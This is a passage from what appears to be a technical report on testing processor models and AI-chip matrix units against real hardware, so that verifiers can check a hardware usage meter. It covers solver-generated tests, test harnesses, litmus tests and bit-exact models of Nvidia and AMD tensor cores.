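Because such a model is built from the chip's observed behaviour, it would copy any undercount and so can't serve as the standard for judging the chip. It also describes only one machine, including behaviour that the manual leaves undefined. A verifier could still use it to look for unexpected behaviour, such as an undocumented instruction that multiplies matrices without adding to the count. That would be a serious finding, and a test suite written from the manual would never try the instruction. The verifier could also compare the models of two chips sold as identical, which should match. The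 tool would probably miss behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger, since it can only describe behaviour that it happens to set off.

### Having a language model draft one

Car makers often have to write software before the chip it will run on is available, so they test it on a simulated chip. Dingler and Boenke (2026), in *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins*, describe a prototype that uses a language model to write the simulated processor. They asked a coding agent to build a model of an Armv8 processor, along with a program to compare it with a trusted simulator. The comparison program ran short tests on both and checked the registers, flags, memory effects and next instruction address. The agent received the mismatches and revised its code, and a revision was kept only if it made the model match the simulator more closely. A person stepped in when the agent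 got stuck.

Dingler and Boenke say the result was accurate across the whole Armv8 instruction set. That would save a great deal of work, since Arm's own specification took years to get into working order. But they describe their findings as qualitative and don't report how many tests they ran or how many mismatches remained. The agent also seems to have written much of the program that checked its work. If that program failed to compare one of the flags, errors in that flag would go unnoticed. A separate check of the model would help, though *LACE* warns that some risk would still remain.

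Using a simulator as the reference also causes a problem, whoever writes the model. A simulator is itself a model of the chip, so agreement with it shows only that two programs match, and the simulator would still need to be tested against the silicon. While writing their RISC-V model, Armstrong and colleagues found and fixed bugs in Spike, the widely used simulator they were testing against. An agent that kept only the revisions closest to Spike would have copied those bugs into its own model.

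Comparing a model with real chips directly tests whether it matches them. Dasgupta and colleagues did this on two Xeons, but note that they tried no AMD processor. According to a bibliography by the research project REMS, Campbell and Stark ran randomly chosen instructions on a model of a small Arm core and on chips from several manufacturers. Using several manufacturers' chips helps to separate a fault in the model from a fault in one company's product. Simulators are still useful for finding a new model's obvious mistakes, because they are cheap and show every register, but they shouldn't be the last check.

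A language model's draft is probably most useful to a verifier as a second opinion. The two sides could have people write one formal model from the agreed text and have an AI agent write another from the same text without seeing the first. Wherever the two models differ, somebody rereads the text. This would catch a mistake made by either author alone, but not one that both made because the text misled them.

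### What the models leave out

The models described so far exist mainly to help people reason about software. Most programs give the same answer on a fast chip as on a slow one, so these models can leave out many chip features that don't affect the answer, but a usage meter depends on those features.

| Usually missing or incomplete | Why the example meter needs it |
|---|---|
| Performance counters | The count is a counter of this kind |
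| Timing | Reports are due every hour |
| Power management | The count must survive power cuts and keep running in low-power modes |
| Firmware | It reads the count and passes it on for signing |
| Debug modes | A debugger that can write to registers might change the count |

Reid's specification leaves out debug features and performance monitoring, and the K model leaves out every instruction reserved for the operating system. Arm's published specification lacked some of what Armstrong and colleagues needed to start Linux, so they wrote the timers and interrupt handling by hand. Their RISC-V model partly covers performance monitoring, because it updates the architecture's counter of completed instructions.

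Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. A tester can run the firmware on a model of the small processor inside the chip that normally runs it. An exact model of timing would be very hard to build, but the meter only needs the maximum number of matrix instructions the chip can complete in an hour. Descriptions of debug and power features usually have to come from the chip's own documents, which the maker may be reluctant to share.

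None of these models describes an AI chip. The example chip would also need a model of its matrix unit, although the count depends only on which matrix instructions complete, not on their results.

### Adding the example meter

Adding the meter to a model takes only a few lines. The version below uses the rounding-up rule for power cuts and leaves out the attended reset.

```
New state:  count, saved      (64 bits each; saved survives a power cut)
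MAX  = 2^64 - 1
HOUR = 8.8 × 10^14            (most matrix instructions in an hour)

After each instruction i:
    if i is a matrix instruction, i completed, and count < MAX:
        count := count + 1

Every hour:
    saved := count

At start-up, before any other instruction:
    count := the smaller of saved + HOUR and MAX
    saved := count

In every report:
    warning := 1 if count = MAX, otherwise 0
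```

The first rule depends on whether an instruction completed. The RISC-V model already computes this for its own counter, so a modeller could reuse the result. With the K model, they would have to add exceptions first. None of the other instruction rules, including the one for `ADDS`, should mention `count`, which a text search of the model can confirm. The search shows only that the model is right on this point, so engineers would have to test the chip to find out whether any instruction on it can change the count.

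Writing the rules out also exposes a gap in the English version, which has the meter add an hour's worth of instructions at every start-up but doesn't require it to save the new total immediately. Without the last line of the start-up rule, which requires this, an operator could still hide work by cutting the power just before each hourly save. Each restart would add the same amount to the same saved value, so the meter would start from the same number however much work the chip had done. With that line, every restart raises the saved value by an hour's worth.

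The code models saving as a single step, so it can't represent a power cut in the middle of a save. To include that case, the modeller would have to split the save into smaller steps and allow a power cut between any two of them.

The verifier and the prover should agree on these lines before anyone runs them against the chip. They should write them from the specification, not the chip's RTL design, because lines copied from the design would reproduce its mistakes.

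The finished model is too slow to simulate a busy chip for long. At 53,000 instructions a second, it would need more than 500 years to run the matrix instructions that the example chip can complete in an hour. This hardly matters when testing the model, because a tester can set `count` to two below its maximum, run three matrix instructions and check whether `count` stops where it should. A secure meter on the real chip is supposed to prevent anyone from setting `count` this way.

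## Running the same tests on the model and on the chip

Setting the example meter's `count` in the model takes one line of code. A chip is harder to work with, because the tester has to put it into a chosen state, stop it after one instruction and get the result out again. One complete test of `ADDS` on an Arm chip would go like this:

1. Choose an instruction, such as the one that adds 1 to register 1 and puts the result in register 0.
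2. Choose a starting state. Register 1 might hold 2^64 − 1, so that the addition overflows.
3. Load the starting state and the instruction onto the chip.
4. Make the chip execute that instruction and stop.
5. Read back the registers, flags and memory.
6. Run the model from the same starting state. It leaves 0 in register 0, sets Z and C, and clears N and V.
7. Compare the two final states.

The comparison has to include everything the test should have left unchanged. *InSPECtor* compared Ghidra's processor descriptions with real chips and found an Arm instruction that should store one byte but was described as storing four. A tester who checked only the first byte would have missed the error.

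On a chip with the example meter, `ADDS` must also leave the count unchanged. Nobody can load a chosen value into a secure meter, so the tester has to read the count before and after the instruction and compare the two readings.

### Getting the state on and off the chip

The equipment and software that carry out steps 3 to 5 make up the test harness. There are three common kinds.

A virtual machine is an isolated environment in which code runs directly on the processor but under another program's control. *InSPECtor* used virtual machines for Intel-style and Arm processors. Linux has a standard interface for writing a virtual machine's registers, setting up its memory and executing one instruction at a time. On Intel-style processors, a flag makes the processor return control after each instruction. If the instruction causes an error, the error can take priority over the flag, and the virtual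 machine may then reset and lose the state the tester wanted to read. *InSPECtor* therefore installed its own error handlers, which return control immediately.

The second option is a debugger, which controls the chip from outside through a debug port. The team used one for the MSP430, a small microcontroller. The chip has no memory protection, so the team had to reset it fully between tests because a stray write could change its settings. They ran about one test every six seconds, compared with 176,404 a second for the Intel-style tests. At those speeds, the 712,668 Intel-style tests take about four seconds and the 124,712 MSP430 tests take nearly nine days.

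The third kind is an ordinary program. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe one in *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation Between Real Devices and CPU Emulators*. It sets the registers to fixed values, executes the test instruction and writes the resulting registers to a file. If the instruction causes an error, a handler records the type of error and still saves the registers. But the program uses some registers itself, so they had to discard every test that used the stack pointer or the frame pointer (another register that keeps track of the program's scratch space). They also discarded branches that executed normally, since these made the program jump to other code.

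| Harness | What a tester can observe | What is hidden or out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Registers, memory and errors, including for many operating-system instructions | Effects outside the virtual machine; exact timing |
| Debugger | Registers and memory, even after a crash; timing to the clock cycle if the chip has a suitable timer | Anything the debug port doesn't expose; very large numbers of tests |
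| Ordinary program | Most registers, selected memory and the type of any error | Operating-system instructions; registers the program needs |

Someone who rents chips by the hour will usually have only the third option. It also relies on the chip more than the others do, because the program saves the registers using the chip's own store instructions. Brucker, Feliachi and colleagues point out in *Test Program Generation for a Microprocessor* that this kind of test assumes the saving code works. That assumption is reasonable when looking for accidental errors, since a broken store instruction would soon cause other failures. It is weaker against a prover who controls the design, because the same circuits that misbehave could also alter the saved values. A debug port reduces this reliance on the chip but doesn't remove it, because the prover may have designed the port too.

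### Choosing the tests

A 32-bit instruction has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns. Each pattern can run with any combination of register values, so nobody can test every case.

The simplest way to generate tests is to pick bit patterns at random, but many of these are not valid instructions. Jiang and colleagues generated 2.8 million random patterns for four Arm instruction sets, and only 37 per cent were valid. In one set, only 4 per cent were. The valid patterns covered just over half of the 1,998 encodings, which are the layouts of fixed and variable bits that Arm uses for its instructions.

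Going through the encodings one by one works better. For each variable part of an encoding, the tester picks a few values, such as the smallest, the largest and some random ones, and combines them. Every pattern made this way is valid. A set of the same size covered all 1,998 encodings and took under four minutes to generate.

This still leaves out cases that arise only when several parts of an instruction take particular values together. Symbolic execution finds them by running the model with letters in place of numbers. For instance, one Arm instruction loads data into four registers that are either one or two apart. If the first is register *d* and the spacing is *s*, the last is register *d* + 3*s*. Arm's specification has a branch for the case where this number is over 31, because the highest register is number 31. Jiang and colleagues' tool passes the condition *d* + 3*s* > 31 to a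 solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions. The solver returns *d* = 29 and *s* = 2, which give 35, and for the opposite condition it returns *d* = 0 and *s* = 1. The tool solved 12,701 such conditions.

However, all of their tests begin with nearly every register at zero, so they vary the instruction's bits thoroughly but hardly vary the data. A test that adds two registers, for example, will usually add zero to zero. *InSPECtor* also varies the data. Ghidra's descriptions break each instruction into simple operations, and *InSPECtor* lists awkward cases for each kind of operation. For an addition, these include an overflow and a result of zero. For a comparison, the two sides are equal or differ by one. A solver then looks for a starting state that produces each case.

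One of the bugs this uncovered is a good example of what random tests miss. An Intel-style instruction called `PACKUSWB` squeezes signed 16-bit numbers into 8 bits, which can hold only 0 to 255. Negative numbers become 0 and numbers above 255 become 255. A comparison in Ghidra's description was off by one, with an effect like this:

```
Correct rule                     Faulty rule
x < 0            gives 0         x < 0            gives 0
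0 <= x <= 255    gives x         0 <= x < 255     gives x
x > 255          gives 255       x > 255          gives 255
                                 anything else    gives 0
```

The two rules differ only when *x* is 255. A random 16-bit number has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being 255, so a tester would need about 300,000 random numbers for a 99 per cent chance of trying it. The largest version of the instruction in the original set converts 16 numbers at once, which reduces this to about 19,000 tests, but that covers only one of thousands of instructions. The solver produces just three tests, with *x* equal to 254, 255 and 256, and the second one fails.

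The example meter has a branch that random testing would practically never reach. The model stops adding to `count` when `count` equals 2^64 − 1, and a random 64-bit number has a 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 chance of being that value. A solver can derive the value from the condition.

To measure the benefit, *InSPECtor* also ran 11 million random tests on the Intel-style description, which took eight hours. These left 38 per cent of the description's rules untested and missed 15 of the 32 known bugs. Generating and running the solver's tests took less than 40 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the solver, since the 32 known bugs are the ones its tests had found. Random tests may have triggered others that nobody looked for.

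For a verifier, the main drawback of all model-based methods is that they find only the branches in the model. A hidden trigger is a branch that exists only in the chip, so the solver never searches for the value that activates it. Finding a hidden trigger generally requires access to the chip's design.

Tests derived from a model also can't include an instruction that the model lacks. Random patterns are better for finding these instructions. *SoK*, a survey of hardware fuzzing, compares tools that search Intel-style processors for undocumented instructions. Sandsifter tried 937 million patterns and found about 4 million undocumented ones. SkipScan, which is more selective, found the same number after trying 242 million. *InSPECtor* found an undocumented MSP430 instruction by luck, because Ghidra's description was loose enough to accept a bit pattern that the manual doesn't include.

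### How many mismatches, and how many bugs

*InSPECtor* generated over 1.2 million tests for five kinds of processor, and 589,713 of them gave a mismatch. The team then grouped tests of the same form of an instruction, which left the 38,920 mismatches quoted earlier. About half of these groups involved instructions that Ghidra's descriptions don't fully implement or parts of the hardware they don't model. Others came from behaviour that the manuals leave open. People worked through the groups and traced the 125 bugs, 87 of them in how Ghidra describes what an instruction does and most of the rest in how it recognises the instruction. Finding the cause took about four hours per bug, or some 500 hours altogether, not counting the time needed to write and test the fixes.

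Jiang and colleagues compared four Arm boards, each with a different version of the architecture, with QEMU, a widely used program that imitates processors. After the discards described above, QEMU and the boards gave consistent results on 88.9 to 94.3 per cent of tests, depending on the board. QEMU differed from at least one board on 155,642 of the 2.8 million tests. The main causes were bugs in QEMU and behaviour that Arm's manual leaves undefined. QEMU's developers confirmed four bugs. One involved a store instruction that Arm's specification says is undefined if it uses register 15 for its address. The board correctly reported an illegal instruction, while QEMU tried to carry out the store and reported a memory error.

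The tests concentrate on unusual encodings, which most programs rarely use, so they don't show that QEMU gets a tenth of ordinary instructions wrong. This shouldn't reassure a verifier much, though, because a prover chooses which programs to run and could choose ones full of unusual encodings.

### Testing several instructions in a row

Processors work on several instructions at once, fetching one while executing another, so an error may appear only when particular instructions follow each other. For example, a meter might miss the second of two matrix instructions that finish close together, an error that testing instructions one at a time would not reveal.

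Sequences are difficult to test because the first instruction changes the state in which the second one runs. Campbell and Stark, in *Randomised testing of a microprocessor model using SMT-solver state generation*, use this example for the Cortex-M0, a small processor core designed by Arm:

```
load r0 from address r1 + r2          (16 bits)
shift r0 left by the lowest byte of r2
branch if the carry flag is set
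add r2 to r0
load r3 from address r0               (32 bits)
```

Both loads need valid addresses, or the test ends in an error. One of their chips has 8 kilobytes of working memory in an address space of 4 gigabytes, and each address must also be a multiple of the size of the data. Random register values would satisfy both loads about once in 2 trillion tries. The solver found this answer, with numbers in base 16:

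```
r1 = FFFFE9F8      r2 = 200018F8
Valid addresses run from 20000000 to 20001FFF.

r1 + r2 = 200002F0       valid (the sum wraps round at 2^32)
lowest byte of r2 = F8   shifting by 248 places leaves r0 = 0, carry clear
r0 + r2 = 200018F8       valid
```

The shift pushes every bit out of `r0`, so the value from the first load no longer matters, and the addition copies the valid address from `r2`. The shift also clears the carry flag, so the processor doesn't take the branch.

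Campbell and Stark combined the model's rules for the instructions, working backwards from the last instruction, until every condition referred to the starting state. They added some conditions that the model lacked, such as the size of the memory and a ban on programs that overwrite themselves. After the solver found a starting state that met the conditions, a debugger loaded it onto the chip over USB, and the chip ran until it reached a breakpoint.

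In a run of 1,000 five-instruction sequences, 105 had no possible starting state. This can happen when one instruction loads a single byte and the next uses it as an address, because no working memory has an address that low. On the other 895 sequences, the chip matched the model in 882 cases and differed in 13, but only in the number of clock cycles taken. Earlier tests had uncovered an error in the model, a check that was the wrong way round. With nine-instruction sequences, the share with no possible starting state rose to 32 per cent, and no new problems appeared.

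Campbell and Stark concede that tests of single instructions could have exposed everything they found, but such tests could not have ruled out other discrepancies. A larger Arm core, the Cortex-M3, runs certain pairs of loads and stores faster than it would run the two instructions separately, and only tests of sequences can show that the Cortex-M0 has no undocumented version of this feature.

Brucker and colleagues automated more of the choice of sequences. They used HOL-TestGen, an extension of a proof assistant, to generate tests from an existing formal model of VAMP, a processor from a German research project. The tool splits the possible inputs into cases, picks one example from each, and writes down the assumption that if the example passes, every other input in that case will too. Readers can then see exactly what the tests leave unproved. With `PACKUSWB`, for example, a test of the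 number 100 would pass, but the written assumption that all numbers from 0 to 255 behave the same way would be false.

The number of test cases grows quickly with the length of the instruction sequences. VAMP has 56 instructions, so there are 56 + 56² + 56³ = 178,808 sequences of up to three instructions. Restricting the tests to the seven logic instructions reduces this to 399. This makes the work manageable but leaves out every sequence that mixes different kinds of instruction.

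The paper's abstract mentions real hardware, but Brucker and colleagues report in their account of the experiments that they had not yet run any on it. They deliberately introduced errors into three basic operations in a copy of the model and ran the tests on that copy. The errors were detected by 282 of 585 arithmetic tests and 531 of 585 tests of loading and storing. Planting errors takes little effort and shows whether a set of tests can detect any. A verifier could do the same with the example meter, for instance by making a copy that doesn't count when the result is zero. Errors in basic operations are easy to catch because nearly every test uses them, so the planted errors should include some that depend on rare values.

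### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a test fails, the model may be wrong, the harness may be faulty, or the specification may allow both results. The chip may also have an erratum, the industry's word for a flaw in a finished product, or someone may have changed the chip's behaviour on purpose.

When a test fails, the easiest check is to run it again. Campbell and Stark saved the random data behind every test so that they could repeat it exactly. If the result changes, it probably depends on something the harness doesn't control, or the individual chip is failing. If the result stays the same, the tester can cut the test down to the fewest instructions that still produce the failure and run it with a different harness.

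Harness errors often come from starting states that the chip would never reach by itself. The Cortex-M0's stack pointer is a multiple of four after a reset and stays that way. The solver's constraints didn't include this rule, so it produced other values, which the chip rejected when the debugger tried to load them. Campbell and Stark had to add the rule as an extra condition. They also had to subtract three clock cycles from every timing, because starting and stopping the test took that long.

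If the harness seems sound, the tester should go back to the specification. *InSPECtor* tested an Intel and an AMD processor and found many differences, most of which the manuals explicitly allow. Four were neither labelled as undefined nor due to features that only one processor had. For example, Intel's processor reads one three-byte pattern as a pause instruction, while AMD's reads it as an instruction to swap two registers. A meter that used instruction bytes to decide what to count could miscount a pattern like this.

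Sometimes a chip violates a clear specification. According to the MSP430's manual, the lowest bit of the stack pointer is always zero, but the chip accepted odd values, which could make one piece of saved data overwrite part of another. Ghidra's description matched the manual more closely than the hardware did, so a verifier should treat the mismatch between the description and the hardware as a fault in the chip.

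Comparing several makers' chips can mislead a tester who doesn't know which parts they share. Campbell and Stark's four chips came from four manufacturers, but Arm designed the processor core in each. A flaw in the core would appear in all four, and might look like an error in the model. This is roughly what happened with the 13 sequences that took too long. All 13 had an instruction in the last word of memory, unlike any of the 882 matching sequences. Campbell and Stark suspected that the core tries to fetch the next instruction in advance and loses a cycle when there is no memory left to fetch from.

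They tested this explanation by requiring the solver to place an instruction in the last word in one large set of tests and to keep every instruction out of it in another. They also built a loop to check that the delay added up over time. On one chip, the same memory appears several times in the address space, and the delay occurred only at the end of the last copy, as the explanation predicts. A second delay affected store instructions on only two of the four chips, which suggested that the cause was in the circuits those manufacturers had added around the core. Arm's documentation describes a memory controller that uses a small buffer to avoid a delay in this kind of situation.

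A verifier could use the same method to test a prover's explanation for a flaw. Suppose the prover says that a meter misses a matrix instruction only when a memory error interrupts the one before it. The verifier can generate 10,000 sequences with such an error and 10,000 without. If the meter also misses instructions in the second group, the explanation is wrong. If it doesn't, the explanation may be right, but the flaw could still be deliberate. The test also gives the verifier an idea of how often the flaw occurs, and so how much work it could hide. A prover could cause memory errors on purpose, so the allowance has to assume the highest error rate that a program can produce.

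When tests produce many harmless mismatches, testers start filtering them out, which can also hide mismatches that matter. *InSPECtor* removed most of the processor-dependent differences by instruction name. This was reasonable for its purpose, but it discards every mismatch in those instructions, harmless or not. A prover who knew which instructions were ignored could hide a deviation in them. A filter for a meter should name the specific flag or register whose value may vary, and it should never ignore a mismatch in the count.

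### Comparing with a set of allowed results

Accepting any result that the specification allows is easy for a single undefined flag. It takes more thought when several processor cores share a memory, because the result then depends on timing. Engineers check this with litmus tests, tiny programs designed so that their possible results reveal the order in which reads and writes take effect. A well-known one uses two cores and two memory locations, *x* and *y*, both of which start at zero:

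```
Core A:  x := 1           Core B:  y := 1
         a := y                    b := x
```

On most modern processors, *a* and *b* can both be zero. This could not happen if the four steps ran one at a time, because at least one core would read the value the other had written. But a core puts its writes in a short queue before they reach the shared memory, and both reads may happen while both writes are still queued. The specifications of Intel-style, Arm and RISC-V processors all permit this. They provide barrier instructions, which a programmer can put between the write and the read to make the core wait.

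| *a* | *b* | Without barriers | With barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 0 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |

A model that executes one step at a time would never produce the result in the first row, so a test based on it would wrongly fail a correct chip that did. A tester therefore first works out which results the specification allows, then runs the program millions of times with slightly different timing and looks for any other result. A single 0, 0 with barriers in place shows that something is wrong. The specification permits 0, 0 without barriers but doesn't require it, so the tester can't conclude anything if it never appears.

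The example meter needs tests like this if its chip has several matrix units that share one counter. Suppose two units finish at the same moment. Each reads 500, adds 1 and writes back 501, so the counter misses one instruction. The litmus test has two units complete one instruction each, starting from a count of *c*. Once both have finished, the only allowed reading is *c* + 2. A reading taken while one instruction is finishing may reasonably be one lower, but the next reading must include that instruction. Without this second requirement, a meter that permanently lost the instruction could pass the test.

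### Comparing chips without a model

Since RISC-V is an open architecture, several companies make processors that are supposed to run the same instructions. A tester can compare how these processors behave and investigate any differences. RISCVuzz, one of the tools that *SoK* covers, does this with several RISC-V processors and emulators. It found undocumented instructions, errors in emulators and a flaw called GhostWrite.

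GhostWrite is a flaw in the C910, a processor core from the Chinese company T-Head. Some of the core's vector instructions let an ordinary program write to any part of the machine's memory, bypassing the protections that keep programs apart. On a chip with a usage meter, a flaw like this could let a program overwrite the firmware or any count that the firmware keeps in memory.

*InSPECtor* tested a RISC-V board with the same core. But Ghidra's RISC-V description doesn't define what vector instructions do, so there were no predictions to check the board's vector results against. RISCVuzz instead took the expected behaviour from other processors.

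This approach is hard to apply to AI chips because usually only one company makes processors for a given instruction set. A verifier could still compare many chips of one model, bought through different channels. Differing results might reveal a few chips that someone had altered after manufacture, but the comparison would miss a flaw in the design, because every chip would have the same flaw and give the same results.

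## Modelling and testing the matrix units of AI chips

Arm and Intel publish manuals for their instruction sets, so a tester who finds a mismatch can usually look up the right answer. Nvidia publishes much less about its GPUs (graphics processing units), the most common AI chips. Programs for these chips pass through two instruction sets. The first, PTX, is an intermediate language that Nvidia documents and that stays roughly the same between chip generations. A tool then translates PTX into SASS, the instructions that the chip executes. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that SASS changes between generations and that Nvidia does not explain it.

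Translation from PTX to SASS can change the number of matrix instructions, which is a problem for a meter that counts them. In *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs*, Raihan, Goli and Aamodt (2018) examined the translated code for Volta, the first Nvidia generation with tensor cores. A PTX instruction that multiplied two 16-by-16 matrices became 16 SASS instructions if the chip kept its running totals in 32 bits, but eight if it kept them in 16 bits. Both versions do 4,096 multiply-adds, so a meter that added 1 for each SASS instruction would record twice as much work for the 32-bit version.

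The translation can also move work to different circuits. Valpey and colleagues describe a PTX instruction that runs on the tensor cores of a Volta chip but on the ordinary arithmetic units of Ampere, a later generation. A meter on Ampere's matrix units would not count it, even if the programmer wasn't trying to hide anything. On the H100, one way of multiplying 8-bit numbers converts them to 16 bits first, so a meter with a subtotal for each format would count the work under the wrong format. The specification therefore has to define matrix instructions at the SASS level and give each kind a weight that reflects its size.

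Nvidia also does not define much of the arithmetic. Ordinary processors mostly follow IEEE 754, a standard that fixes every bit of the result of each addition or multiplication. A matrix unit that followed it would have to round after every step, which takes extra circuitry that AI work rarely needs. Nvidia's PTX manual describes the order of addition and the rounding as "unspecified", so anyone who wants an exact model has to infer both from the chip's results.

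### A sum of four products

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number after 1 is 1 + *u*, where *u* = 2^-23. If a matrix unit adds four products equal to 1, *u*/2, *u*/4 and *u*/4, the total is exactly 1 + *u*, which fits in 32 bits, but some chips return 1.

To add numbers of different sizes, the unit first lines up their binary points, much as people line up decimal points on paper. It has room for only a certain number of places, and it drops any digits that fall off the right-hand end. With two places more than the 32-bit format needs, nothing is lost:

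```
          23 places       2 extra places
1         1.000...000     00
u/2       0.000...000     10
u/4       0.000...000     01
u/4       0.000...000     01
total     1.000...001     00        = 1 + u
```

With one extra place, both *u*/4 terms disappear. The total is 1 + *u*/2, which the unit cuts to 1 when it converts the result to 32 bits. With no extra places, all three small products disappear.

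*Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) generalizes this method. The test adds *u*/2, *u*/4, *u*/8 and so on to 1, with the last term repeated so that the total is always 1 + *u*. The longest such sum that the unit computes correctly shows how many extra places it has, if the unit adds all the terms at once.

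The sum above can't by itself show when the unit rounds. A processor that rounds to the nearest number after every addition also returns 1, because 1 + *u*/2 is a tie and the standard's rule for ties sends it back to 1. Reversing the order gives it away. The processor then adds *u*/4 and *u*/4 to get *u*/2, adds *u*/2 to get *u*, and finally reaches 1 + *u*. A unit that lines up all four products at once gives the same answer in either order. Four short sums are enough to tell five designs apart:

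| How the unit adds | 1, *u*/2, *u*/2, 0 | 1, *u*/2, *u*/4, *u*/4 | *u*/4, *u*/4, *u*/2, 1 | 1, *u*/2, *u*/4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to nearest after each addition | 1 | 1 | 1 + *u* | 1 |
| No extra places, then truncates (Nvidia V100) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One extra place, then truncates (A100) | 1 + *u* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two extra places, then truncates (H100, B200) | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* | 1 |
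| Exact total, rounded once to nearest (AMD MI100) | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* | 1 + *u* |

The last sum is 1 + 3*u*/4, which truncation cuts to 1 but rounding to nearest raises to 1 + *u*. The rows for named chips apply to 16-bit inputs with a 32-bit result. A verifier could use the sums as a quick check that a chip is the model its owner claims. However, they can't distinguish an H100 from a B200, and a chip built to deceive could imitate another.

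### Using a solver to find the sums

Finding sums that distinguish between possible designs is slow by hand, so Valpey and colleagues automated it. They wrote several possible designs as formulas, used a solver to find inputs on which two designs would give different answers, and ran those inputs on a GPU. They tested three generations of tensor core (Volta, Turing and Ampere), using one graphics card for each.

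The results corrected an earlier finding that tensor cores round towards zero. For 2 − 2^-40, rounding towards zero should give 2 − *u*, the largest 32-bit number below 2. The Volta and Turing cards returned 2 because they dropped the 2^-40 while aligning the digits, before subtracting. The earlier tests missed the difference because dropping digits early gives the same result as rounding towards zero when all the numbers being added are positive.

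They also looked at the extra places a unit needs for carries at the left-hand end of the sum. Adding five numbers can require three. A solver took just over a minute to find inputs that showed Volta and Turing have all three. Ampere adds nine numbers at once and should need a fourth, but neither of two solvers could find a test for it in six hours. Khattak and Mikaitis could not confirm the fourth place in their later work either, and they assume it exists because the arithmetic seems to require it.

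A solver can only select from designs that someone has written down. This limitation mattered for Volta and Ampere, whose formal model omits a feature that changes the results of many ordinary sums.

### Eleven GPUs and three versions of the model

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found the missing feature by adding random tests. They studied 11 Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the recent B200. They built a first model of each chip from targeted sums like the ones above. They then ran both on millions of random inputs, examined the mismatches, corrected the model and repeated the process.

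The first version did badly. In one comparison of 100,000 random sums of 16-bit numbers, it disagreed with the V100 on 22.5 per cent, the A100 on 15.5 per cent and the H100 on 13 per cent. An older published description of the V100 disagreed on 55.4 per cent. The cause of the errors in the first version was a strange one, in which two equal products can lead to different totals:

```
On a V100:
(1.5 × 1.5)  + u + u  gives  2.25 + 2u
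(1 × 2.25)   + u + u  gives  2.25
```

In binary, 1.5 × 1.5 is 10.01. The unit leaves the product in that form, with 23 places after the point, so there is room for each *u*. But the chip stores the input 2.25 as 1.001 × 2. To line up the other products with this number, the unit shifts them one place to the right, and each *u* is cut off.

With this feature added, the second version matched the V100 on every test. It still failed on the other chips for extremely small inputs in two of the formats. A user of the software had reported this problem on GitHub. The third version matched all 11 GPUs bit for bit on every test. Most batches of tests had 10 million sums, and one had 100 million.

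This is good evidence, but an earlier, incorrect version of the model also matched the chip on all or nearly all sums in some batches. Without the second correction, the model disagreed with the A100 on only 0.006 per cent of a batch of 100,000 sums chosen to use tiny numbers, or about six sums, and it made no errors on another batch of tiny numbers. Testing every input is impossible, because 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers can take about 10^77 combinations of values. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that their tests are sufficient because the circuits they infer are simple, with few special cases that the tests could miss. That is reasonable for a chip whose designers were only trying to save space and power, but it gives little assurance that a chip has no hidden triggers. The models also leave out Nvidia's 4-bit and 6-bit floating-point formats.

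The same method works on AMD's chips. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, modelled three generations of AMD's data-centre GPUs and compared the models with the hardware on 10 million sets of random inputs. The oldest, the MI100, adds standard 16-bit products in groups of four. It adds products in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range and fewer significant digits, in groups of two. It keeps every digit of the products and rounds once at the end of each group. Earlier researchers had reported that it kept only three extra places. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make different makers' matrix units agree exactly. A verifier who wants to reproduce Nvidia results to the last bit therefore needs the right Nvidia chips or an exact model of them.

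### Adding up thousands of products

For 16-bit inputs, an H100 tensor core adds 16 products at a time to a running total. A single entry in a large matrix product may need thousands of products, and the software determines how they are grouped. It could add 576 products in one chain of 36 steps, or split them into three parts of 192, total each part and add the three totals. The two methods round at different points, so their answers may differ in the last few bits. Most programs use the grouping set by cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. Its code is secret, and the grouping depends on the sizes of the matrices.

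Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, inferred these choices from the hardware's outputs. They set all but three of the products to zero. The three were 1,024, −1,024 and a number too small to change 1,024 when added to it. If all three are in the same part, the small number is lost when added to 1,024, the −1,024 cancels the 1,024, and the answer is zero. If the 1,024 and −1,024 are in a different part from the small number, they cancel there and the answer is the small number.

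On one sum of 576 products, they put the small number in position 0 and moved the pair along. The answer was zero until the pair started at position 192, when it became the small number. After that, the answer was zero only when the pair started at position 383, because the pair then straddled another boundary and its two halves were not added together until the final addition. The library had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192 products.

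By repeating such experiments, they wrote their own matrix programs to copy cuBLAS. On a GB300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, they compared the two on 110,813 random combinations of matrix sizes, with ten sets of inputs for each. The results matched bit for bit on 110,753 combinations. The other 60 differed because of a bug in cuBLAS, which sometimes leaves out the end of a long sum. For example, if both matrices contain only ones and each entry of the result is the sum of 8,648 products, every entry should be 8,648, but cuBLAS can return 8,640. The programs also matched cuBLAS on the GB200 and H100 whenever this bug did not occur.

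Because of this bug, a verifier who re-ran an honest prover's work with software that added all 8,648 products would get a different answer. The matrix sizes that trigger the bug depend on both the chip and the library version, so the prover would have to declare both.

Yang and colleagues also wrote a program that reads two compiled GPU programs and decides, without running them, whether they will always give identical results. They tried it on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 programs. Whenever it reported that two versions were equivalent, their outputs matched on every test. It often fails to recognise equivalent versions, but this is safer than wrongly reporting that two versions are equivalent. A verifier could use such a tool to check that a prover's faster version of a program does the same arithmetic as the declared one. However, it reads PTX, so it can't detect a change made in the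 translation to SASS.

A verifier without Nvidia hardware would have to combine this work with the tensor-core models. The programs that copy cuBLAS reproduce its grouping but rely on real tensor cores for the sums inside each group. The models reproduce those inner sums, but the software that comes with them combines the groups in one simple order and is not designed to match cuBLAS.

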